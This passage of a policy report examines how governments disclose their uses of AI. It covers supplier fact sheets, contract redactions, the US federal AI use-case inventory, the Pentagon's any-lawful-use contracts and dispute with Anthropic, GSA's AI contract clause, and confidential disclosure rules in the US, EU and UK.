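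Suppliers' answers tended towards marketing because they had good reason to treat the form as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list, where a city may come across a product for the first time. One supplier told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and another wanted more room to show how its product differed from the competition. Suppliers promised to "revolutionize government operations" and to provide "tireless" support. One answered the question about performance by reporting that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which might interest a manager but does not show whether the reports were accurate.

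Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist in a small city told interviewers that the programming did not matter as long as the AI solved the problem. Other officials wanted details of the training data but admitted that their agencies might struggle to interpret them. Many suppliers build on models from larger companies and cannot find out what went into them.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the form to start a conversation and should not rely on it to judge quality. Kim and Kesari go further. They want states to make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract, and to require suppliers to update them whenever the scope of use changes. Suppliers could then no longer leave fields blank. But the update rule would work only if the supplier knew about the change, and suppliers of general-purpose software often don't know which tasks their customers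 have added. Agencies would also have to report new uses.

### Commercial secrecy

Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they expected anything they wrote to reach their competitors through a public list or a freedom-of-information request. They most wanted to protect how their products worked, including their prompts, internal rules and methods for adapting models. "That's our edge", one said. Small companies without legal staff worried most.

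In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract for its data platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group led by Palantir. When it published the contract the following month, 417 of the 586 pages were completely blank, according to the Good Law Project, a campaign group. The redacted material included passages on the protection of personal data. Patients could read the platform's five use cases in public announcements but could not check many of the terms meant to hold the company to them.

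Palantir has answered critics of its NHS work by saying that the health service controls the data and that the company may process them only on the NHS's instructions. This is a claim about the contract, so readers would want to see the relevant clauses. The company may well have had legitimate secrets elsewhere in the contract, such as prices or security details, but publishing the clauses on permitted uses would not have exposed either.

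NHS England published the contract under the older, policy-based rules. Under the Procurement Act, a buyer may withhold commercially sensitive information only if there is also an overriding public interest in withholding it, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. The public interest condition should make it harder for buyers to black out hundreds of pages at a supplier's request. But the buyer applies the test first, and outsiders have to contest a redaction without knowing what it covers.

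Secrecy can also cover the rule that decides a person's case. Kim and Kesari describe a state agency in Idaho that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying it was a supplier's trade secret. A stated use such as "calculating benefits" would not have been enough for a person contesting the result, to whom the method matters as much as the use. The suppliers' objection to disclosure is also most serious in such cases. Before signing a contract, a government could insist on the right to disclose any formula that determines what people receive from the state, because a supplier that cannot accept the term is still free to walk away.

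The commercial objection to disclosure is much weaker for intended uses, because suppliers already advertise what their products do, and the secrets they described to the researchers were about methods. An exception would be a novel application that competitors have not thought of, in which case a buyer could delay publication until the award. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest designing disclosure for different audiences, which would let a government publish the intended use and keep technical answers for its own reviewers.

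### The missing link between contracts and registers

Registers rarely include costs or contract terms, so an outsider who wants that information has to match each entry to its contract. The simplest way to help is to put the contract number in the register.

The United States tried this in 2024, when OMB told agencies, in *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), to give the Procurement Instrument Identifier, the unique number of a federal contract, for systems developed under contract. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, presented this as a gain in transparency, writing in *AI in Action* (2025) that OMB had expanded the inventory "to link use cases to specific agency contracts and solicitations". With the number, a reader could look up a contract in federal spending records and see what it cost and whether the agency had extended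 it. But the question referred to systems "developed" under contract, so an official using an off-the-shelf product could reasonably have left it blank.

In 2025 OMB stopped asking agencies for the contract number. Agencies now state whether they purchased the system from a vendor or developed it under contract or in-house, and give the vendor's name. FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* describes the change as part of an effort to streamline reporting. The new question covers purchased products more clearly, but a vendor's name is much less useful than a contract number, since a large company may hold dozens of contracts with one department.

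AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists every vendor name that agencies gave for uses they had designated high-impact. It draws on the website's *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a copy rebuilt from OMB's data file. Only 115 of the 445 high-impact entries name a vendor. Some of the other 330 are probably in-house systems, but readers cannot tell which from the blank field alone.

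Even a completed field may not name a company. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for four uses of facial recognition, although it disclosed their purposes, such as investigating child sexual exploitation. The FBI put "AI Service Provider" for three licence-plate readers. A national laboratory listed Python, a programming language. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) does name a supplier, the Japanese company NEC, in six entries, mostly for checking travellers' identities. But readers cannot tell whether CBP has one contract for all six or several, so they cannot tell what any of the six uses costs.

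Britain's procurement platform provides part of a solution. It automatically gives each purchase and each contract an identifier, which buyers must also include when they publish payments. If a register entry carried the same identifier, a reader could follow a use from the tender to the latest large payment. The link would help officials too. In 2026 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that four agencies, including the Department of Defense, were not prepared to share lessons from AI purchases through a common repository, because their policies did not require them to collect any. As a result, they were missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on data rights and testing.

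A contract number would still not cover every use. Martorana reported that agencies had developed about half of the uses in the 2024 inventory in-house, and these may have no tender that describes them. Other uses depend on another body's purchase. In its entry for Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for officers in the field, ICE says that NEC supplies CBP and that ICE "does not contract directly with NEC". The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives lists Palantir software that it accesses through a state law enforcement system, and gunshot-detection technology that it accesses through state and local ones. To trace those uses to a purchase, an outsider would need the contract number of the body that paid, which may be a state or local police department.

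## The case that uses of general-purpose AI cannot be listed one by one

Linking a register entry to a contract helps only if somebody can say what the use is, and sceptics doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI. They argue that an agency that buys a chatbot for its staff has in effect bought thousands of small uses, which change faster than officials can record them. In their view, a complete list would take a lot of staff time and give the public very little information.

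OMB, the White House budget office, runs one of the most detailed reporting systems in the world, yet it partly agrees that uses cannot be listed one by one. In its 2025 guidance, OMB wrote that AI was becoming so common in agencies and commercial software that it was "impracticable to require individualized reporting" of every use of an off-the-shelf product.

### One licence, thousands of uses

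*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million people in the US Department of Defense used its main AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the platform's first five months. The department is exempt from the federal inventory, but if it had to report and one in a hundred of those users had found a single task worth recording, it would have had about 13,000 entries to publish. All the agencies that do report filed 3,611 together for 2025.

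Before writing those entries, officials would have to agree on what counts as one use. Developers build a fraud-detection model for a definite task, but users decide what to do with a chatbot. Two offices whose staff do the same work might describe it differently, one as "help with correspondence" and the other as six kinds of letter. The longer list would make the second office look more open, or more reckless, than the first.

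General-purpose AI is also much easier to put to a new use than older software. The benefits agency's manager needed only to write new instructions. The federal inventory comes out once a year, and OMB only encourages agencies to update it in between, so staff may have dropped a use by the time the public reads about it. The uses listed in a tender can be out of date for longer, because a contract can run for years. An official who has to state the uses in advance, and knows that staff will think of more, has a strong reason to write something as broad as "document analysis". Sceptics would prefer an openly broad category to a detailed list that is already out of date.

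Listing every use separately would also burden both agencies and readers. OMB's form for an individually reported use has 23 fields, plus nine more if the use is high-impact and fully deployed. Some fields, such as the name of the bureau, are quick to fill in, but an agency that rents a chatbot may be unable to describe the data behind the model if the supplier keeps it secret. In a small agency, the same official may fill in the forms and check risky systems, so describing email drafts could take time away from those checks. A journalist looking for software that ranks benefit claimants would have to search through thousands of entries about polishing memos.

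The size of this burden is unclear. OMB's guidance contains no estimate of how long an entry takes, and an official who already knows the system might finish one quickly. The argument is strongest for uses that nobody outside the agency would care about, which are probably most of what staff do with a chatbot.

### How consolidated reporting works

Agencies have a statutory duty to report their uses of AI, so OMB could not simply drop commercial AI from the inventory and settled on consolidated reporting as a compromise.

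1. The agency checks whether it uses commercial AI for any of twenty listed tasks.
2. For each task, it answers yes or no for the whole agency. The published lists also name the product and may estimate the number of licences or users.
3. It reports any high-impact use separately, on the full form, even if the task is on the list.
4. It also reports separately any use that is not on the list. Officials who are unsure whether to report a use should "err on the side of inclusion".
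5. It sends everything to OMB and posts a public version on its website. For the 2025 inventory, the deadlines were 22 December 2025 and 28 January 2026.

The twenty tasks are mostly ordinary office work:

| Kind of work | Listed tasks |
|---|---|
| Writing and reading | Drafting documents; improving written communications; using AI tools in word processors; summarising long reports |
| Meetings, email and time | Scheduling internal meetings; logging time spent on tasks; transcribing or summarising meetings; prioritising incoming emails |
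| Publicity and news | Editing images and videos; scheduling social media posts; selecting news articles |
| Data, code and search | Making charts; writing code; searching for agency information |
| Equipment and computer systems | Managing security controls; sorting help desk tickets; cataloguing items in a storage room; unlocking phones by face recognition |
| Travel | Planning routes; booking accommodation |

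Few outsiders need to know more about how an agency books its hotels. But using AI to prioritise emails could matter a good deal at a benefits agency, where a request for an emergency payment may be ranked last. OMB relies on the agency to notice this and report the use as high-impact.

### The trade commission's eleven rows

The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency that investigates whether imports harm American industries, publishes a list of its AI uses. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists of a short statement and a table with eleven rows, each marked "Y" for yes. Nine rows list Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, for tasks such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. The other two list Meltwater, for news, and SAP Concur, for travel. The commission says it found no other AI uses that it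 had to report.

Every row gives the number of licences or users as "1-100". An outsider cannot tell whether five people use Copilot or a hundred, or whether the same people use it to draft documents and to write code.

The table names the products but not the contracts. It describes the tasks only in OMB's words and omits whom they affect, how much weight the output carries and which uses the commission has ruled out. "Generating first drafts of documents" could mean drafting a staff newsletter or part of a report that leads to a tariff, and a company facing that tariff would want to know which. If the AI's output had been a principal basis for such a decision, the commission would have had to report the use separately, so the company can infer that the commission did not think it was, but cannot see the reasoning.

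Reporting each use separately would have meant nine full entries for Copilot, with up to 207 answers, many of them identical. The company would perhaps not have learned much more from them. The table is probably enough for most of what the commission's staff do with Copilot. The exception is any drafting that feeds into the commission's investigations, which one entry could have covered.

### What the checklist does not ask

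In 2024 agencies had to state whether each use they reported was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025 they instead answered once per task on a checklist. Das and colleagues compared the fourteen tasks on both lists and found that the share of agencies reporting each one had risen. For summarising long reports, it rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Some of the rise reflects wider use of AI, but some probably comes from the new format, because an agency can now say yes once instead of filing an entry for each use. The checklist may give a more accurate picture of how common these tools are, which supports OMB's approach.

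In the 2025 file, 37 of the 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but OMB did not ask them what data staff put into it or who checks its output. Das and colleagues conclude that there is now no account of the individual uses of the most widespread federal AI.

The reporting burden explains why OMB did not want a separate entry for every Copilot task, but not why it left out questions about data and oversight altogether, since an agency could answer them once for all its staff. For example, an agency could state whether employees may enter personal information into Copilot and whether a person must check a letter before it goes to the public. Thirty-seven such statements would add little to a file that agencies already have to submit.

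### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Consolidated reports at least list tasks. In 2026 the Department of Defense went further and bought AI on any-lawful-use terms, which let the government use a model for any legal purpose.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department in an AI strategy memo to include such language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, quotes the memo's instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and takes it to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Hegseth wanted speed because he considered slow adoption a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The department also wanted to ensure that a supplier could not switch off a model or refuse a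 task in the middle of an operation. This is a military version of the argument that nobody can list the uses in advance.

Anthropic had signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department in July 2025. Claude also ran on classified networks through software from Palantir. The company was willing to do military work but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said neither had ever been a use case in its Pentagon contracts. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), which cited an unnamed person familiar with the talks, the department offered terms with some of Anthropic's wording. Anthropic thought these terms would still let the department set the limits aside when it saw fit.

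On 27 February the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies the government considers a threat to its security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

Anthropic and the department disagreed about who decides. Anthropic wanted written prohibitions it could enforce itself, and the department wanted to judge what the law allowed.

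### The terms OpenAI published

Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. The company said it hoped to ease tensions between the government and AI developers, and it asked the department to offer the same terms to everyone. It also said its safeguards were stronger than those in any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. Bloomberg reported that the agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour. OpenAI said it would enforce these exclusions partly by running the models only in the cloud, behind safety systems it controls, and that its employees with security clearances would work alongside officials.

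On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an amendment. Under the new wording, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

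Tillipman doubts that these terms restrict the department much. They allow any lawful use, with exclusions defined by existing laws and policies, which the government interprets. The word "intentionally" could exempt surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI would probably have to seek a remedy months or years later. She considers the company's technical controls more promising, because they could block a forbidden use as it happens. But she points out that outsiders don't know which provision would take precedence if those controls blocked a lawful use.

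The public can read the passages that OpenAI chose to release and its summary of the exclusions. OpenAI has not released the full agreement or, as of Tillipman's article in March, said what kind of contract it is. The kind of contract determines how the parties settle disputes. The public knows Anthropic's position mainly from its statements and press reports about the negotiations.

On 1 May the department signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Martin reported that the department said it would deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". That phrase excludes only what is already illegal. Outsiders learn the suppliers and the type of network, but not the tasks, the people affected or how much weight the AI's output will carry.

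### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that she considered the designation punishment for the company's criticism and that the government planned to appeal. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

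On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

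The appeals ruling weakens the idea that suppliers can enforce limits on excluded uses on the public's behalf. The majority accepted that the government may treat a supplier's power to enforce its limits as a security risk. Other companies now have a reason to accept vaguer terms, or not to disclose the terms they want.

By late October, Anthropic was selling to civilian agencies again, though the litigation continued. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, had secured a 40% discount on Claude. Agencies pay for the amount of text the models process, with no minimum purchase. Spending under such a deal shows how much an agency uses the models, but not what it uses them for.

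### The civilian clause

In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would have extended any-lawful-use terms to civilian agencies. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. A benefits agency that bought a summarising service on these terms would have had a contractual right to sort claims with it, even if the supplier's policies prohibited that use.

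Companies objected, and GSA published a much revised draft on 17 June. The revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this retreat from the any-lawful-purpose licence among the new protections for contractors. GSA also dropped the rule against refusals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

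GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulations that applies immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and mentions none to the licence, which suggests that GSA kept the narrower version. The clause now expressly covers AI in document and productivity tools, and it does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally. The government may suspend a model at any time. The clause prevails over a supplier's own policies or terms of service where they conflict, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

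A licence limited to the contract's purposes would bind the agency as well as the supplier to the stated use, although a broad description would still allow almost anything. Timm, in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, complains that the June draft would have required contractors to disclose their AI without requiring GSA to disclose its own.

The final clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, or that would let someone infer its non-public activities or priorities. So GSA expects the use of a model to leave informative records. Its March draft had required suppliers to provide tools for keeping "detailed records of all processing activities". An agency could sample such records once a year and publish the main kinds of task, after removing anything personal or sensitive. This would take much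 less work than asking every employee, although staff might object to the monitoring.

Billing records could also help an agency identify uses. A market analyst quoted by Wilkinson warned that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of AI costs, and the agency could start by asking those users what they do. A sudden rise in one office's bill might mean that somebody had built the model into a routine. But cost is a poor guide to a use's consequences, since writing software can take far more text than drafting a letter that refuses a pension.

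### Reporting by risk

The most common reply to the sceptics is that agencies need to list only the uses with serious consequences. OMB already requires agencies to report high-impact uses individually. The benefits agency would file an entry for its sorting queue but not for its email drafts, and the number of entries would no longer depend on the number of staff.

Agencies classify their own uses of AI, and a high-impact label brings extra work, which gives them a reason to avoid it. Timm, a lawyer who represents government contractors, found more than 50 uses of generative AI and related tools in procurement or administration in the inventories that civilian agencies published in 2026. Agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. Timm says there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with such tools is high-impact, because it affects who wins a contract. This goes too far, because an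 official who reads every bid and uses AI only to check for missing pages is not relying on it as a principal basis for the decision. Still, one high-impact use in more than 50 seems low, and outsiders cannot check the other classifications.

Some agencies also assess the product when they should assess the use. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, its internal watchdog, published a review of chat tools in clinical work. It found that the department had not classified its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact because leaders had compared AI chat with using a search engine. The inspector general called the analogy flawed. The same chatbot can help one employee word an email and another summarise a patient's history, so a single classification for the product will be wrong for some uses.

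Classifications can also change without much explanation. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had placed in the highest risk categories in 2024 and found that 44 were no longer in the equivalent category a year later, mostly with no reason given or only a stock sentence. A public entry lets outsiders question such a change. A use that goes straight into the consolidated checklist has no entry of its own, so nobody outside would notice the decision.

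Reporting by risk works best for uses that an office sets up deliberately. To create the sorting queue, a manager had to write instructions, connect the service to the claims and tell staff to follow the result. Any of those steps could have prompted a register entry, which the manager could have written in a few lines. The argument that listing uses is impractical is weak here, even if the agency sets up something similar every week. It is much stronger for uses that employees improvise. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient's symptoms may be doing something consequential, but there is no project, no manager setting it up and no obvious point at which to report it. For such uses, rules on what staff may do are more realistic than a register of each use.

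### Listing what the buyer has ruled out

Such rules suggest another reply, which is to publish the excluded uses. A chatbot may have too many permitted uses to list, but an agency could fit its prohibitions on one page and would not have to revise them whenever staff found a new permitted use. The benefits agency could announce that "staff may not use the service to rank, delay or refuse claims". The manager's queue would then break a published rule, and a claimant who had waited six extra weeks could cite that rule.

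Outsiders can respond to published exclusions, as they did with OpenAI's agreement. They had only a few sentences to read, but they noticed gaps, and the company changed the wording within days. Tillipman notes that this took an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a boycott by users. An ordinary contract for office software would attract far less attention.

A useful exclusion names an action that an outsider could recognise, such as ranking claims. An exclusion that covers only unlawful uses adds nothing to the law, and one that covers only "intentional" uses invites disputes about intent. The rule "Staff may not use AI to make final decisions" would still allow the sorting queue, because a human decides every case.

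The Pentagon objected to a private company restricting the armed forces, and that objection would not apply to limits an agency sets for itself. Civilian agencies could adopt such limits without risking a dispute with their suppliers. Defence and intelligence agencies might refuse to publish theirs, because an adversary would learn which uses they had ruled out.

A list of prohibited uses cannot replace a description of actual uses. Claimants would learn from the published rule that AI does not rank their claims, but not that it summarises their letters and sometimes leaves out a sentence that matters. Someone also has to check that staff follow the rule, because without an audit or a complaints process, an agency could break it unnoticed.

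### Describing the model once

The British government has tried to reduce the work of completing individual records. In March 2024 it revised the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the form that public bodies use for its register. According to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), a post by the government team then in charge of the standard, the new version groups information about models and datasets separately. This makes it easier to apply to "commodity models deployed in different use cases".

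An agency that uses one language model for both letters and claims can therefore describe the model once, copy that description into each record, and write new text only about the task, the people affected and the role of the output. The American form would also suit this approach. About eleven of its 23 fields, such as the supplier, the training data and the security approval, would often have the same answer for every use of a product in the same office. For the trade commission's nine Copilot tasks, reusing those answers would cut the number to be written from 207 to about 120.

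A shared description answers part of the cost argument, but the remaining fields are harder to fill in. Copying the supplier's name takes seconds, whereas working out whether an AI summary has influenced a decision may take a conversation with the people who use it. A shared description also does not help an agency find uses it does not know about, and someone needs to be responsible for keeping it up to date. When a supplier replaces the model, one correction can update every record that links to the description, but if staff have pasted the old text into each record, they will have to find and correct every copy.

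## The case for confidential disclosure of sensitive uses

An agency may have good reason not to publish a precise description of how it intends to use an AI system. Details of a fraud check could help fraudsters, and details of a targeting tool could help an enemy army. Advocates of confidential disclosure want agencies to give the full description to overseers with security clearance, such as legislative committees, inspectors general and data protection authorities, and to tell the public less or nothing.

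### How publication could do harm

Suppose the benefits agency disclosed that its AI sends claims with handwritten receipts to the slow queue. Dishonest claimants would start typing their receipts. The agency would lose a useful warning sign, and honest people with handwritten receipts would still have to wait.

Police forces have a similar worry about suspects. If suspects knew that detectives can search images from shop cameras but not from buses, they could plan routes that avoid shops. Armies worry about revealing what they can do. An enemy that read an entry about software that spots aircraft in satellite images would know to disguise its aircraft. If the register were thought to be complete, an enemy that found no such entry would conclude that it didn't need to.

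Intelligence officials also make what lawyers call the mosaic argument, that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. A foreign intelligence service could match thousands of register entries to contract notices and watch for entries that appear or vanish. An official deciding whether to publish one entry sees only that entry, so a case-by-case test will tend to underestimate the risk.

Cleared readers may also get better information, because officials who write for the public tend to leave out error rates, doubts and weak points. A committee that reads about these in private can ask sharper questions than members of the public who are told only that a tool "supports investigations". For some uses, such as choosing military targets abroad, the people affected cannot vote or appeal in the country using the AI, so a domestic overseer may be the only outsider able to object.

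### What the evidence supports

Some of the clearest evidence of gaming comes from Colombia, where the government scored households for poverty and gave social benefits to those below a cut-off. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), found that a suspicious number of households began to score just under the cut-off at about the time local officials received the formula. The increase was larger in places with closer mayoral elections, which suggests that local politicians were involved. The harm came from releasing the formula, and Colombians already knew before then that the government used the scores to allocate benefits.

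Military adversaries adapt too. In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres could stop image-recognition software from identifying an aircraft. The Russians didn't need a register for this because they could learn from Ukrainian drones and missiles.

The well-known story about Osama bin Laden's satellite phone is weaker evidence against publicity than it sounds. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that he stopped using the phone soon after a newspaper mentioned it in August 1998. But Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post pointed out in 2005 that the press had reported on the phone as early as 1996, and that American missiles had struck bin Laden's camps the day before the 1998 article appeared. Bin Laden may have stopped using the phone because of the missile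 strikes.

Announcing a check can even improve compliance. In 1995 Minnesota's tax department warned a random group of taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian (2001) found that people on low and middle incomes then reported more income than a comparison group, while those on high incomes reported less. A fraud office could expect the same mixed result from announcing that it uses AI, because most people would become more careful but a few with good advisers might find a way round it.

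The Dutch government used the gaming argument to justify secrecy about SyRI, a system that linked official databases to predict which residents might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It withheld the risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew how it worked. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation for violating the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

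In their rules, neither OMB nor the British government cites a case of a register entry helping someone defeat an AI system. Both are relying on a forecast, which could still be right, since an agency that suffered such harm would have little reason to publicize it.

The danger also depends on which of the five questions an entry answers. Stating the task and the people affected seldom helps anyone evade a check, because claimants already assume that somebody looks for fraud. Stating how much weight the output carries is riskier, because a fraudster who knows that staff look only at claims the AI flags can treat an unflagged claim as safe. Published exclusions can also help evaders, as when a police force announces that it does not scan faces at railway stations. For a few uses, such as a tool that recognises the habits of one smuggling network, the task itself is the secret.

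The method is usually the most sensitive part, although some methods still work after they are published. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya. Decision rules that accounted for how hard each signal was to fake worked better than ordinary ones when people knew the rules and had a reason to cheat.

### Who can read the secret record

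Each jurisdiction omits some uses from its register and lets agencies withhold information about others. The jurisdictions differ most in whether anyone outside the agency receives the information kept from the public.

| Jurisdiction | Outside the register altogether | Withheld from the public | Who receives the withheld record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, and national security systems elsewhere | Uses or details that freedom-of-information law protects | OMB |
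| European Union | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | High-risk systems for policing, migration and border control | The Commission and certain national supervisors |
| United Kingdom | Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, and tools whose existence officials cannot confirm | Details that the Act would protect | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
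| Canada | Uses that officials may keep secret under access-to-information law | Details that the same law protects | Security review bodies, when they ask |

### The United States

OMB's exclusions depend partly on who uses the AI and partly on the system it belongs to. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a "national security system", which federal law defines as one used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, or critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition excludes systems for routine administration, such as payroll. The Department of Homeland Security therefore has to report AI that helps with its payroll, while the Department of Defense does not, even though a payroll tool is no more secret there.

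The exemption affects overseers as well as the public. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined generative AI at 12 agencies but reviewed the inventories of only 11, because the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting rules.

A civilian agency that withholds a use from its public list still reports it to OMB. Government Executive (2026) reports that OMB confirmed it is the only office to which agencies must report. OMB can compare agencies and press them to fill in missing fields, but it is part of the president's executive office and serves an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly.

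National security agencies got their own rules in October 2024, when President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. Agencies had to describe each use, its purpose, its intended benefits and risks, and how they were managing those risks. The inventory went to the president's national security adviser, who also helps run the policies the AI serves.

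The framework also required some public reporting. Departments had to publish lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories they added, with classified annexes where necessary. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year but had to tell the national security adviser within three days. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had to publish yearly totals of waivers. Privacy and civil liberties officials had to report on AI oversight at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as possible.

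The framework also publicly listed nine prohibited uses, some with exceptions. For example, agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, and they had to keep a human involved in actions critical to the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. The White House kept these exclusions public for about nineteen months, although defence and intelligence agencies might be expected to refuse to publish them.

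President Trump ended those rules on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was part of that guidance, so its inventory requirement lapsed too. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". His memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban relies on the law to set its limit, as the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies do.

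EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that nothing replaces the old list of prohibited uses, the high-impact category or the minimum safeguards. A replacement may still come. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems and a new classified annex. The policy must include reporting requirements and be as consistent with the civilian rules as is "appropriate". As of early December, neither document seems to have been announced. Until the policy appears, no published White House rule requires the national security agencies to list their high-impact uses for anyone.

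A classified annex to a presidential memorandum differs from a confidential register because it contains instructions to agencies and need not record what they have done. The public knows little about the annex to the 2024 memorandum beyond the White House's statement at the time that it covered sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

Congress uses annexes too. Each year's intelligence authorisation act refers to a classified schedule that sets spending for particular activities. The schedule may fund a programme that depends on AI even if no one has written a description of the use. Laws requiring agencies to report to Congress often call for an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, so the public can read the main text and the committees can read all of it.

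Congress sometimes asks about one specific kind of use. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Department of Defense to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. This reporting requirement is narrower than an inventory but more demanding, because the committees control the department's budget and know what information they requested.

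### The European Union

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company does the work. Because the exemption depends on purpose, a European defence ministry cannot rely on its status alone, as the Pentagon can. The Act covers systems sold for both military and police work, and any later use of an army's surveillance software to help the police with ordinary crime. But the EU's treaties leave national security to national governments, which will usually be the first to decide whether a purpose counts as national security.

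The closed section of the EU database, where police, migration and border authorities will register their high-risk systems, requires less information than the public one. Suppliers must still state the system's intended purpose, but they don't have to describe its data or how it works. The agency using the system gives its own details and a link to the supplier's entry, but not the summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which a public housing office would have to publish.

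A cleared official who reads only the database may therefore learn less about a border agency's risk score than the public learns about a tool for allocating flats. National supervisors can learn more because they receive the full rights assessment and can demand documents. For these fields, the Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. When a police force has built its own system, the technical file stays on police premises, where only supervisors' staff with the right clearance may read it.

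This gives the EU, on paper, the most independent readers of confidential disclosures among the four jurisdictions. The closed section has no track record yet because the high-risk duties for these areas now begin in December 2027.

### The United Kingdom

Britain requires central government departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) excludes bodies that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover, such as the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

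For everyone else, officials imagine that a member of the public has requested a full internal record of the tool under the Act. If they would release the record, they publish it. If they would black out parts of it, they remove those parts or make them less specific. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, which the government expects to be unusual. The recognised grounds for withholding information include national security and the risk that people could game the tool.

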